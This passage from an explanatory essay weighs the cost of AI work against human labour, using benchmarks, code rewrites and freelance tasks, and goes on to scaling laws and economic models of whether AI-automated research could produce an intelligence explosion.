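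Even if efficiency is limited, machines can still be made larger. A machine that did a thousand times the computation of a brain at the same efficiency would draw 20 kilowatts and use $2 of electricity an hour.

Speed would be harder to get. Cannell estimates that an artificial brain that draws 10 watts at normal speed would need 10 kilowatts to think a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to think a million times faster. Each hour's worth of thinking would still use about a tenth of a cent of electricity. But a brain-sized object giving off 10 megawatts of heat would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. Designers would have to settle for a lower speed or spread the machine out, which would make its signals travel further.

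Cannell is quite optimistic about costs. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that, if researchers knew what is still unknown about the brain, they could train a brain-sized model for around $1 million on about 1,000 GPUs of that time. The same chips could then run about a thousand copies at 1 kilowatt or less each. With better hardware, the world's power supply might eventually support up to a trillion such minds. If critics are right that the brain is far from the limit of energy efficiency, the energy could cost even less.

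### Neurons in a dish

Companies could try to match the brain's efficiency by building computers out of neurons. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, began selling one, the CL1, in 2025. It keeps about 800,000 human neurons, grown from stem cells, alive on a grid of electrodes for up to six months. It costs about $35,000 to buy, or $300 a week (about $1.80 an hour) to rent over the internet.

The tasks it has done are simple. In 2022, researchers at the company reported that an earlier dish of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons had learned to play the video game Pong. Within five minutes, the cells returned the ball more often than chance would predict, though still badly. In 2026, after about a week's work, a programmer got a CL1 to play the shooting game Doom. The neurons did better than random play but much worse than a good human player. Ordinary software turned the game into electrical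 pulses and the cells' responses into moves, so it is hard to say how much of the skill came from the neurons.

The neurons in a CL1 use almost no energy, but the equipment around them uses much more. A rack of 30 CL1s draws up to about 1,000 watts, or about 33 watts per unit. A human brain uses less power than one unit and has 100,000 times as many neurons. Buying enough CL1s to match the brain's neuron count would cost nearly $4 billion, and the neurons wouldn't form a brain.

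Larger cultures could share pumps and electronics, so both figures could fall a lot. A more basic disadvantage is that nobody can copy what one dish has learned into another, or save it before the cells die. Neuron cultures use less electricity, which is one of the smaller costs, but they lack lossless copying, which reduces the cost of AI more than any other feature. For now, the CL1 makes more sense as a laboratory instrument, for example for testing how drugs affect neurons.

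### Chips that imitate neurons

Neuromorphic chips are ordinary silicon laid out more like a brain. They keep memory beside the circuits that use it, and many of them compute only when an artificial neuron fires. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) ranks them above GPUs in energy efficiency, and GPUs above ordinary processors. However, Perrier bases this ranking on an assumption that neuromorphic chips waste fewer operations, not on measurements.

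Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, is one of the largest neuromorphic systems. It has 1,152 chips, 1.15 billion artificial neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. Intel says it can do up to 20 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, slightly more than a single Rubin does on slightly less power. Intel reports about twice as many operations per watt for some networks, but those networks leave out up to nine in ten of the usual connections. Hala Point is a research prototype and has no market price.

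IBM's NorthPole has produced better results on a language model. IBM reported in 2024 that 16 of the chips ran a model with 3 billion weights 47 times faster than the most energy-efficient GPU it tested, and used 73 times less energy than the fastest GPU. The two comparisons are with different GPUs, and the test favoured quick answers, whereas GPUs do best on total output. Each NorthPole holds only about 224 million bytes, so it would take over 2,200 of them to store a model with a trillion 4-bit weights. Two Rubin chips could store the same model.

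None of these machines has matched ordinary chips in useful work per dollar on general AI tasks. Neuromorphic chips can make sense in a hearing aid or a remote sensor, where a battery has to last for months. In a data centre, a chip that used no electricity would save only about 25 cents of a $5 hourly rent, so it would also have to be nearly as cheap to make as a GPU that does the same amount of work. Neuromorphic chips may have the best chance at sites that can't get a bigger grid connection, where a more efficient chip would let the owner do more work without waiting years for power.

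## What the same work costs from AI and from people

An hour on a rented chip costs about $5 and an hour of an expert's time about $100, but customers pay for finished work that they can accept. An AI system may need several attempts to produce it, and someone has to check each one. The measure that matters is therefore the expected cost of one accepted result:

expected cost = (running cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

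Each attempt has a running cost, which is the price of the computing, and a checking cost, which is the price of finding out whether the attempt succeeded. A system that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. If each attempt costs $3 to run and $50 to check, an accepted result costs an average of $106, including $100 for checking.

The formula assumes that checks catch every failure and that attempts are independent. Attempts often aren't independent, because a system that misunderstands a task once may misunderstand it every time. A buyer can avoid paying for repeated failures by trying the AI once and hiring a person if it fails. If the AI succeeds 40% of the time and a person charges $1,000, this saves money on average when running and checking the one attempt costs less than $400, which is also the formula's break-even point.

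### Fifty physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Each agent was a language model with software that let it search the web and run its own programs. Specialists supplied the problems, often by changing a calculation they had already published, for example from five dimensions to four. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring field would take much longer. The researchers converted the answers to numbers that were easy to grade and hard to guess.

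OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right for $116, or about $2.37 per correct answer. An expert's eight-hour day at $100 an hour costs $800, roughly 340 times as much. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical $200 for checking each attempt, enough to pay for two hours of the expert's time, because in real research nobody has the answer in advance.

| Agent's model | Correct out of 50 | Running cost per problem | Cost per correct answer | The same with a $200 check |
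|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 | $206 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 | $223 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 | $297 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 | $372 |
| GLM 5.3, at list prices | 21 | $6.23 | $14.84 | $491 |

DeepSeek's model is the cheapest before an expert checks the answers, but with checking it costs 80% more than Astra because the expert spends so much time on its wrong answers. Astra with checking costs about a quarter as much as having the expert do the work. If Astra were free to run, its total cost, including checking, would fall from $206 to $204, while halving the checking time would save about $100.

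Experts also miss some errors when checking answers. If the expert missed one wrong answer in ten, about 8% of the answers accepted from DeepSeek's model would be wrong, compared with 0.2% of Astra's. That difference could matter more than the price when other work depends on the calculation.

People make mistakes too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. For a fair comparison, we therefore have to divide the expert's price by the expert's success rate as well.

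Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and all the other agents failed it too. Paying for a hundred more attempts might not have produced a correct answer.

The problems were also well suited to AI. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. Somebody had already turned a broad topic into a precise question. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems, or at switching to an easier one when they get stuck, so a physicist who can buy calculations for a few dollars still has to decide which ones are worth doing.

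### Machine-checked proofs

Checking work costs almost nothing when a computer can do it. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from a mathematics competition for university students. The problems are written in formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer verify every step of a proof. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports an average cost of $17.86 per problem for its system and $73.98 for a competitor called Aleph.

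Those averages hide large differences between problems. The researchers made eight attempts at each of two problems, and seven succeeded on the first but only one on the second. The 16 attempts cost about $7,900, or roughly $500 each, so a proof cost around $570 for the first problem and $4,000 for the second. Even if the researchers had stopped work on each problem at the first success, these two problems would have accounted for nearly half of what they spent on all 672.

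The cost of AI work also depends on how the buyer pays. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that cost less than $5 per problem on a flat-rate subscription, though the same work would have cost about $29 at list prices. Chandra and colleagues paid $180 for a subscription to GLM 5.3 and used it for work that would have cost $683 at list prices. A developer may lose money on its heaviest subscribers, so a low subscription price doesn't prove that the work is cheap to supply.

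### Rewriting GitHub's software

In 2026 GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot coding assistant, replacing TypeScript with Rust, a language that generally produces faster programs. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led the work. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's accounting, the AI use cost about $120,000 and the work took roughly three weeks of his time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

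Toub doesn't estimate what the team would cost, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* assumes $300,000 a year per engineer in its cost estimate for a similar project. At that rate, five engineers would cost $1.5 million for one year, while the AI bill and three weeks of Toub's time come to about $137,000.

This leaves out his colleagues. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that they reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs, so "one engineer" is true only in a narrow sense. Still, to cancel out the saving, they would have had to spend about four and a half engineer-years on it, which would mean 16 people working on nothing else for the project's 14.5 weeks. Toub, quoted by Downie (2026) in *Making the migration affordable*, writes that the rest of the team kept adding features throughout.

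The estimate of a year or two could be too high, since The Pragmatic Engineer notes that engineers tend to exaggerate how long a project will take when they don't want to do it. But it is in line with an easier project at the software company Sentry, which finished converting 95,000 lines from JavaScript to TypeScript in 2021. That took about ten engineers a year and a half and cost an estimated $2 to $4 million, or $21 to $42 a line. GitHub's rewrite cost about 17 cents a line, not counting the colleagues' time. Lines of code are a crude measure because AI may write more than it needs to, but that could hardly explain a hundredfold difference.

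But GitHub probably didn't save $1.4 million. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says in its summary that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents", so without AI the company would most likely have kept the old software. It gained a faster program, which may be worth much more or much less than a team's wages. When AI makes new projects worthwhile, the wages people would have earned for the same work are a poor guide to how much customers will pay for the AI.

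Rewriting an existing program also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do and automated tests can compare the two. The team that moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to another programming language in 11 days had a test suite with a million checks. Willison (2026) reports an estimated price of $165,000 for the AI use, which the team didn't have to pay because it works at Anthropic, which makes the AI. According to Engineer's Codex, AI agents miss behaviour of the old system that nobody wrote down, and new products are harder because no existing program defines the right result.

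Both success stories come from companies that sell the AI they used. Companies rarely publish long articles about rewrites they abandoned, so these two cases show that AI rewrites can succeed, but not how often they do.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers much more varied work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour. Half cost $200 or less. AI agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers. Trained reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it was at least as good as the freelancer's.

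In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 managed it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each managed it on about 21%, so the agent that solved nearly every physics problem failed at almost four out of five freelance jobs.

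The success rate determines how much a buyer can afford to spend on running and checking each attempt:

| Best agent | Success rate | Break-even on the average project ($633) | Break-even on a $200 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 |

In 2025, a client who spent even half an hour checking the AI's work would probably have lost money. Now clients can afford a proper check. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) that Fable reads and $40 for every million it writes, so an attempt that reads 5 million tokens and writes half a million costs $60. Suppose the client then spends an hour, worth $50, checking the result. Trying the AI first and hiring a freelancer if it fails would save an average of $151 on a $633 project but lose an average of $27 on a $200 one, assuming the AI is equally likely to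 succeed at both.

Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of savings called autoflation, the percentage by which the cost of all the projects falls if a buyer uses the cheapest method that works for each one. If the AI fails at a project, the formula uses the freelancer's price. The formula leaves out money spent on failed attempts and on finding out that they failed, so it gives the savings of a buyer who knows in advance which projects AI can do.

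Real clients are also at a disadvantage compared with the reviewers because they don't have a finished human version to compare with the AI's. The researchers also excluded physical work and projects that require talking to the client. But a client can ask an AI to correct a nearly finished job, which is often much cheaper than starting again.

AI currently looks cheapest when compared with the most highly paid people. A few dollars of computing replaces $800 of a physicist's time, but AI fails at most design and media jobs that freelancers do for $22 an hour.

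### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

METR measures AI progress by how long a task, in hours of human work, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length, called the model's time horizon, has grown exponentially. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the price of using AI to do an hour's worth of human work was growing too.

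He used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, grows with spending on computing. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives an hourly cost, which he compared with $120 for a human software engineer. At their cheapest points, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Costs rose steeply as the models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Because o3 fails half the time on tasks of that length, an hour of successful work would cost $700, before the cost of checking it.

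Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend shows what AI can do when money hardly matters, and ordinary use will fall further behind it. He warned that his sample was small and that METR had estimated the prices for GPT-5 and o3 from an older model, so those estimates may be several times too high.

A more serious problem is that the chart shows spending limits, while a customer pays only for what a run uses. A high limit raises the horizon mainly by letting the model finish a few very long tasks, and most other tasks cost far less than the limit. In METR's data on individual runs, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29 at public token rates. For recent models, successful runs on tasks near the horizon have cost around 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend.

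The lower figures make AI look somewhat cheaper than it is, because a model is more likely to succeed at the cheaper tasks. But they are closer to what a company would pay, since it can stop any run that gets too expensive. On this evidence, the price of computing probably hasn't kept AI from doing longer tasks.

Failures could still make long tasks expensive. Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every hour of a task. In this model, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. The table below assumes that for each hour the work would take a person, running the agent costs $5 and checking its work costs $25.

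| Length of task | Person at $100 an hour | Agent with a one-hour horizon | Agent with an eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $60 | $33 |
| 2 hours | $200 | $240 | $71 |
| 4 hours | $400 | $1,920 | $170 |
| 8 hours | $800 | $61,440 | $480 |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $31 million | $1,920 |

Lengthening an agent's horizon from one hour to eight makes an eight-hour task 128 times cheaper, even if the price of computing stays the same. An agent also becomes uncompetitive quite suddenly, soon after tasks grow longer than its horizon.

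Dividing the task helps just as much. If the weaker agent does eight hours of work as eight separate one-hour pieces, and someone checks each piece before the next begins, the total is $480 instead of $61,440. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes a similar approach at GitHub, where developers replaced one component at a time in 128 separately reviewed changes. But this works only when people can tell early whether a piece is right. Nobody can check the first tenth of a research strategy this way if the strategy's value becomes clear only at the end.

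### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

Deutsche Bank estimates that AI of a given quality gets about 13 times cheaper each year. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of what developers charge for a model that reaches a given test score. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that this price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and Emberson and Roodman found in 2026 that it falls 13-fold a year on average across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science.

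These rates are higher than the fourfold yearly fall that the DeepMind researchers assume for the underlying cost of computing. Prices also fall when companies accept smaller profits or serve customers more efficiently. Cutting profits can lower prices only so far. If 70% of a price is profit, giving up all of it makes the product 3.3 times cheaper, once. The fourfold rate is therefore safer for long forecasts. The $1 billion workload would fall below $1,000 in ten years at that rate, and in less than five and a half at 13-fold a year.

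The price of the best available performance can rise because developers keep finding ways to get better results by spending more. By Ord's figures, over about seven years the largest models grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they produced per task grew about 100,000-fold. A customer's bill can rise even when the price per token falls. Anthropic cut its token prices with Fable 5.2, but a customer who gives the new model longer jobs may still spend more.

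Both trends can hold at once, and if they do, a high initial price delays the point at which AI becomes cheaper than people. Suppose AI can do a certain job but at first costs ten times as much as a person. If its price falls fourfold a year, it becomes cheaper than the person after about 20 months, or after five years if it starts at a thousand times the person's price. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the delays are about 11 months and 2.7 years.

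Only the computing gets cheaper this way. Where checking is most of the cost, as in the physics example, the total will hardly fall unless machines also do the checking and people trust the result.

Some buyers have to buy the newest AI before its price falls, because a company that defends its network with last year's AI may lose to an attacker who uses this year's. Genewein and colleagues expect that in this kind of competition, cheaper AI would lead both sides to use much more of it, so total spending could rise.

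### A ceiling on wages

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens to wages when computers can do all economically valuable work. He assumes that replacing any worker takes a finite amount of computation. No employer would then pay a person more than the cost of that computation:

highest hourly wage = computation needed to replace an hour of work × price of computation

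An expert who charges $100 an hour could keep charging that if renting the chips to replace them cost $143 an hour. If the chips cost $1.40 an hour, the expert would have to accept $1.40 or find work that people value for other reasons, such as wanting to deal with a human.

The price of computation in this formula depends on what else the chips could do. Suppose a chip can earn $500 an hour on scientific research that no person could do, and could also replace an accountant who charges $50. Its owner would lose $450 an hour by assigning it to accounting, so the accountant keeps the job. For this reason, people in Restrepo's model may go on doing some work that isn't essential to growth. Wages don't have to collapse, but nearly all further growth comes from adding computers, so labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

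What people charge for the same work limits what AI companies can charge. If the first superhuman systems need $1,000 of computing to replace an hour of expert work that costs $100, employers will keep the experts, and a developer that matched the experts' price would lose $900 an hour. To cover its costs, the developer would have to sell work that people can't do at all, or can't do fast enough, to customers who value the result at more than $1,000 an hour. If the price of computing fell by three quarters each year, the cost would drop below $100 in about 20 months. But if superhuman research is so valuable that everyone bids for the same chips, the price of renting them will fall more slowly or even rise, and people will keep doing ordinary work for longer.

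## Whether progress beyond human level gets too expensive

Work that today's AI can do gets cheaper every year, but a system far beyond human level would probably need much more compute. Developers can keep improving their systems as long as their effective compute grows as fast as the amount needed for each further improvement. Most disagreement about superintelligence is about these two growth rates and how they would change once AI did the research itself.

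### The price of a smaller error

Language models first learn to predict text in a stage called pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the usual measure of error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model sees the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. At 50% the loss would be about 0.7, and at 100% it would be zero. Averaging the loss on each word over a long text gives the model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity.

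A scaling law relates the loss to the resources used in training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The 1.69 is a floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable however good the model is. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. A developer who increases N and D together in the best proportions gets

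L = 1.69 + k/C^0.154

where C is the computation in FLOP and k is a constant. Extra computation reduces only the part of the error above the floor:

| Cut in the error above the floor | Computation needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 times as much |
| 50% | 90 times |
| 75% | 8,100 times |
| 90% | 3 million times |

Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024 and got a steeper curve, on which halving the error takes about 50 times as much computation. On either curve, the second halving multiplies the computation required by the same factor as the first but removes only half as much error.

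Running out of text would make this worse. With the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3, the last term of the formula adds 0.084 to the loss no matter how large the model is. Ten times as much text would reduce that to 0.044, but people may not have written that much text worth learning from. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around the shortage fairly smoothly by having models generate their own training data through practice in simulations and in the real world. The formula doesn't cover that kind of training.

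### From error to ability

A loss curve doesn't show where a model reaches human level. People are poor at guessing the next word, and Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even a small version of GPT-3 did it better. So we can't tell from the curve how much more computation a superhuman system would need than a human-level one.

A small fall in loss can reflect a large gain in ability. Suppose that one token in every thousand is the decisive step in a proof, and a better model raises its chance of predicting that token from 1% to 50%. Its average loss falls by only ln(50)/1,000, or about 0.004. If the model instead learns that a company's programmers indent their code with four spaces, its loss might fall by more without the model becoming any more useful. Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for AI developers, notes in an account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 that small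 improvements in loss can change a model's behaviour disproportionately. But a developer can't predict from this which small improvements will do so.

Ability can also rise while the loss stays the same. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover scaling laws, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss doesn't depend on this second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models. The scores come from an index that combines results on many tests, and the third column follows from the loss.

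| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much scores improve without better prediction, using 19 downloadable models. Among models with equal loss, scores on a similar index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. A scaling law for loss therefore leaves out much of what developers get for their money, though it also leaves out the cost of reinforcement learning and longer answers.

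### More computation without more money

By DeepMind's estimates, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year before rounding (1.5 for hardware × 2.5 for spending × 3 for algorithms). The true rate could be higher, because Genewein and colleagues cite one study that puts algorithmic progress at about 6-fold a year, which would raise the growth in effective compute to 22.5-fold.

Spending is the factor most certain to slow down. The five largest technology companies are spending roughly $560 billion on AI this year. If that grew 2.5-fold every year, it would reach about $55 trillion in 2031, nearly half of the world's present output. The table shows how fast effective compute would grow if one or more of the factors stopped growing.

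| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25-fold | 30 billion-fold | 2.9 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 3.4 million-fold | 4.6 years |
| Algorithms | 3-fold | 59,000-fold | 6.3 years |
| Hardware | 1.5-fold | 58-fold | 17 years |

Suppose the first AGI needs a $200 billion cluster and a superintelligence needs a thousand times as much effective compute. Buying that much at once would cost $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. But a developer that kept its budget at $200 billion could reach that level after 4.6 years of better chips and algorithms. If superintelligence needed a million times as much, the wait would be about nine years. On these trends, each extra factor of ten delays an affordable superintelligence by only a year and a half.

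The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate on a flat budget. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and each year they have had far more computing power to run them on. Without that growth, algorithmic progress might slow as well.

The effect of a thousandfold increase is also uncertain. Under the 2022 formula, it would cut the error above the floor by about 65%. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities for ability. If each equal gain in ability requires multiplying computation by the same factor, exponential growth in effective compute produces only steady gains. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. They don't think anyone can say for certain which will happen, and the result could fall in between.

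### When AI does the research

So far the three growth rates have come from outside the AI systems, mostly from the work of human researchers and engineers. If AI systems take over that work, both the effort and the recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation will change as the systems improve, and forecasters will have to specify how.

Economists who study research use a more specific version:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

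A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do. R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the remaining discoveries get harder. If β is 1, doubling A halves its growth rate unless research effort goes up.

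If AI does all of the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. With λ = 1, constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1. Recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence, which gives the same absolute gain every year, corresponds to r = 0.5.

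Small differences in r have very large effects. The next table assumes that λ is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183% longer | 4,500 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 13 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 8 months |

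The value of r won't stay constant. Any given task must require some minimum amount of computation, so returns to software research have to fall eventually, and an explosion with r above 1 would end when they did. Nobody knows whether developers could get ten or thirty more doublings before then.

Progress also continues when r is below 1, provided that developers keep getting more or better chips, because the number of AI researchers then grows with both software efficiency and hardware. Software efficiency eventually grows exponentially, at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of computing. If r is 0.7 and computing grows 1.5-fold a year, that is about 2.6-fold a year, not far below today's pace. An r below 1 would therefore prevent an explosion, but it would not by itself keep AI near human level.

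### How hard research is getting

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad and others cite results like this as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

But the same figures give a high value of r. If A and research effort both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort grew about 7% a year and transistor counts about 35% a year, so r was about 5. Research on chips did get much harder, but its results grew far faster than the difficulty. For productivity in the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures give an r of only about 0.3, and AI software could resemble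 either chips or the whole economy.

The same calculation works for AI, but whether r is above or below 1 depends on what we count as research effort and how fast algorithms have improved. Genewein and colleagues' factors imply that computing has grown 3.75-fold a year while algorithms improved 3-fold. If we measure effort by computing, r is ln(3)/ln(3.75), or 0.83. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year instead, r is 1.36. If we measure effort by the number of researchers, and that number grew 1.5-fold a year (a hypothetical figure), r is 2.7 even if algorithms improved only 3-fold.

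In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought considered values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 as their central estimate. They thought automated research would probably fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, but probably not more than ten. Epoch AI's researchers estimated a value of about 0.8 from the history of the chess program Stockfish. Chess is a narrow field, but it has unusually good records of what each improvement achieved.

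An r of 0.83 would also slow progress for a developer with a flat budget and only human researchers. If the computing available for experiments grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, algorithms would eventually improve only about 1.4-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 2.1-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, and a thousandfold increase would take a little over nine years. That is twice as long as in the earlier table, but progress would still be far from stopping.

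### Not enough chips for experiments

Testing a new training method requires training models. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, objected in November 2026 that these experiments need chips, which are scarce no matter how many AI researchers a developer can run. People at Epoch AI have made the same objection.

A simple formula shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that

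research effort = researchers^0.5 × experiments^0.5

With a hundred times as many researchers and the same number of experiments, effort rises only tenfold. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but if useful experiments have to be as large as the latest models, the number of experiments stays the same and effort rises by 41% instead of 100%. This halves the effective value of r, so Davidson's central estimate of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and each doubling takes 26% longer than the last instead of 11% less time. Progress would accelerate only if r as originally defined were above 2.

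The formula may be too pessimistic, because better researchers can waste fewer experiments by choosing more promising ideas, finding bugs before a run starts and learning more from small models. It may also be too optimistic. If researchers and computing can't replace each other at all, a million AI researchers waiting for chips achieve no more than a thousand. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily leading AI developers could substitute researchers for computing. The data suggested that they could do so easily when fitted one way, but hardly at all when the fit allowed for experiments having to grow with the largest models.

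METR's October 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic provides some evidence on whether chips are a bottleneck. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that additional AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast, even though the growth of computing hasn't accelerated, which shouldn't have happened if chips were a strict bottleneck. Davidson considers the strictest version of the objection refuted, but still finds it plausible that a shortage of chips will matter later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers couldn't discover them without bigger machines.

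Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI research will be fully automated soon, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow, which "still could go either way". He expects full automation to make progress two or three times faster even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

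AI researchers may deserve less credit for progress in the same period. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by about a factor of two. OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer, and AI agents were then too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic sped up in late 2025, perhaps because it benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. Epoch AI also found that three of four measures of ability began to rise two or three times faster around the time that reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, didn't accelerate.

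Davidson answers that anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up should conclude that research is more productive than expected, which also makes an intelligence explosion more likely. This is only partly convincing, because reinforcement learning could have been a single unusually good discovery. One such discovery is weak evidence against Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find.

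### The loss figures of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so the loss is the best guide to the pace of progress. He also thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

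METR's finding that the loss is now falling about seven times faster comes from these data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, all tested on the same unpublished code from OpenAI. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Other reasonable fits give ratios from 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Under an ordinary scaling law with steady growth in effective compute, the loss should instead fall by a little less each year as it gets closer to the floor.

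The pattern might partly come from the way OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, that the test set is small, and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period. Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, which would improve their results on a test made of code. That is less worrying given Ivanov's results, in which the downloadable models ranked much the same on code as on web pages. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's and the two companies use different test data.

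OpenAI may have been catching up, which is a more ordinary explanation than self-improving AI. The loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes this to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for two years. When OpenAI solved the problem in about March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use a large stock of chips that it had not fully used before. Averaged over the whole four years, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate and a third of the recent one.

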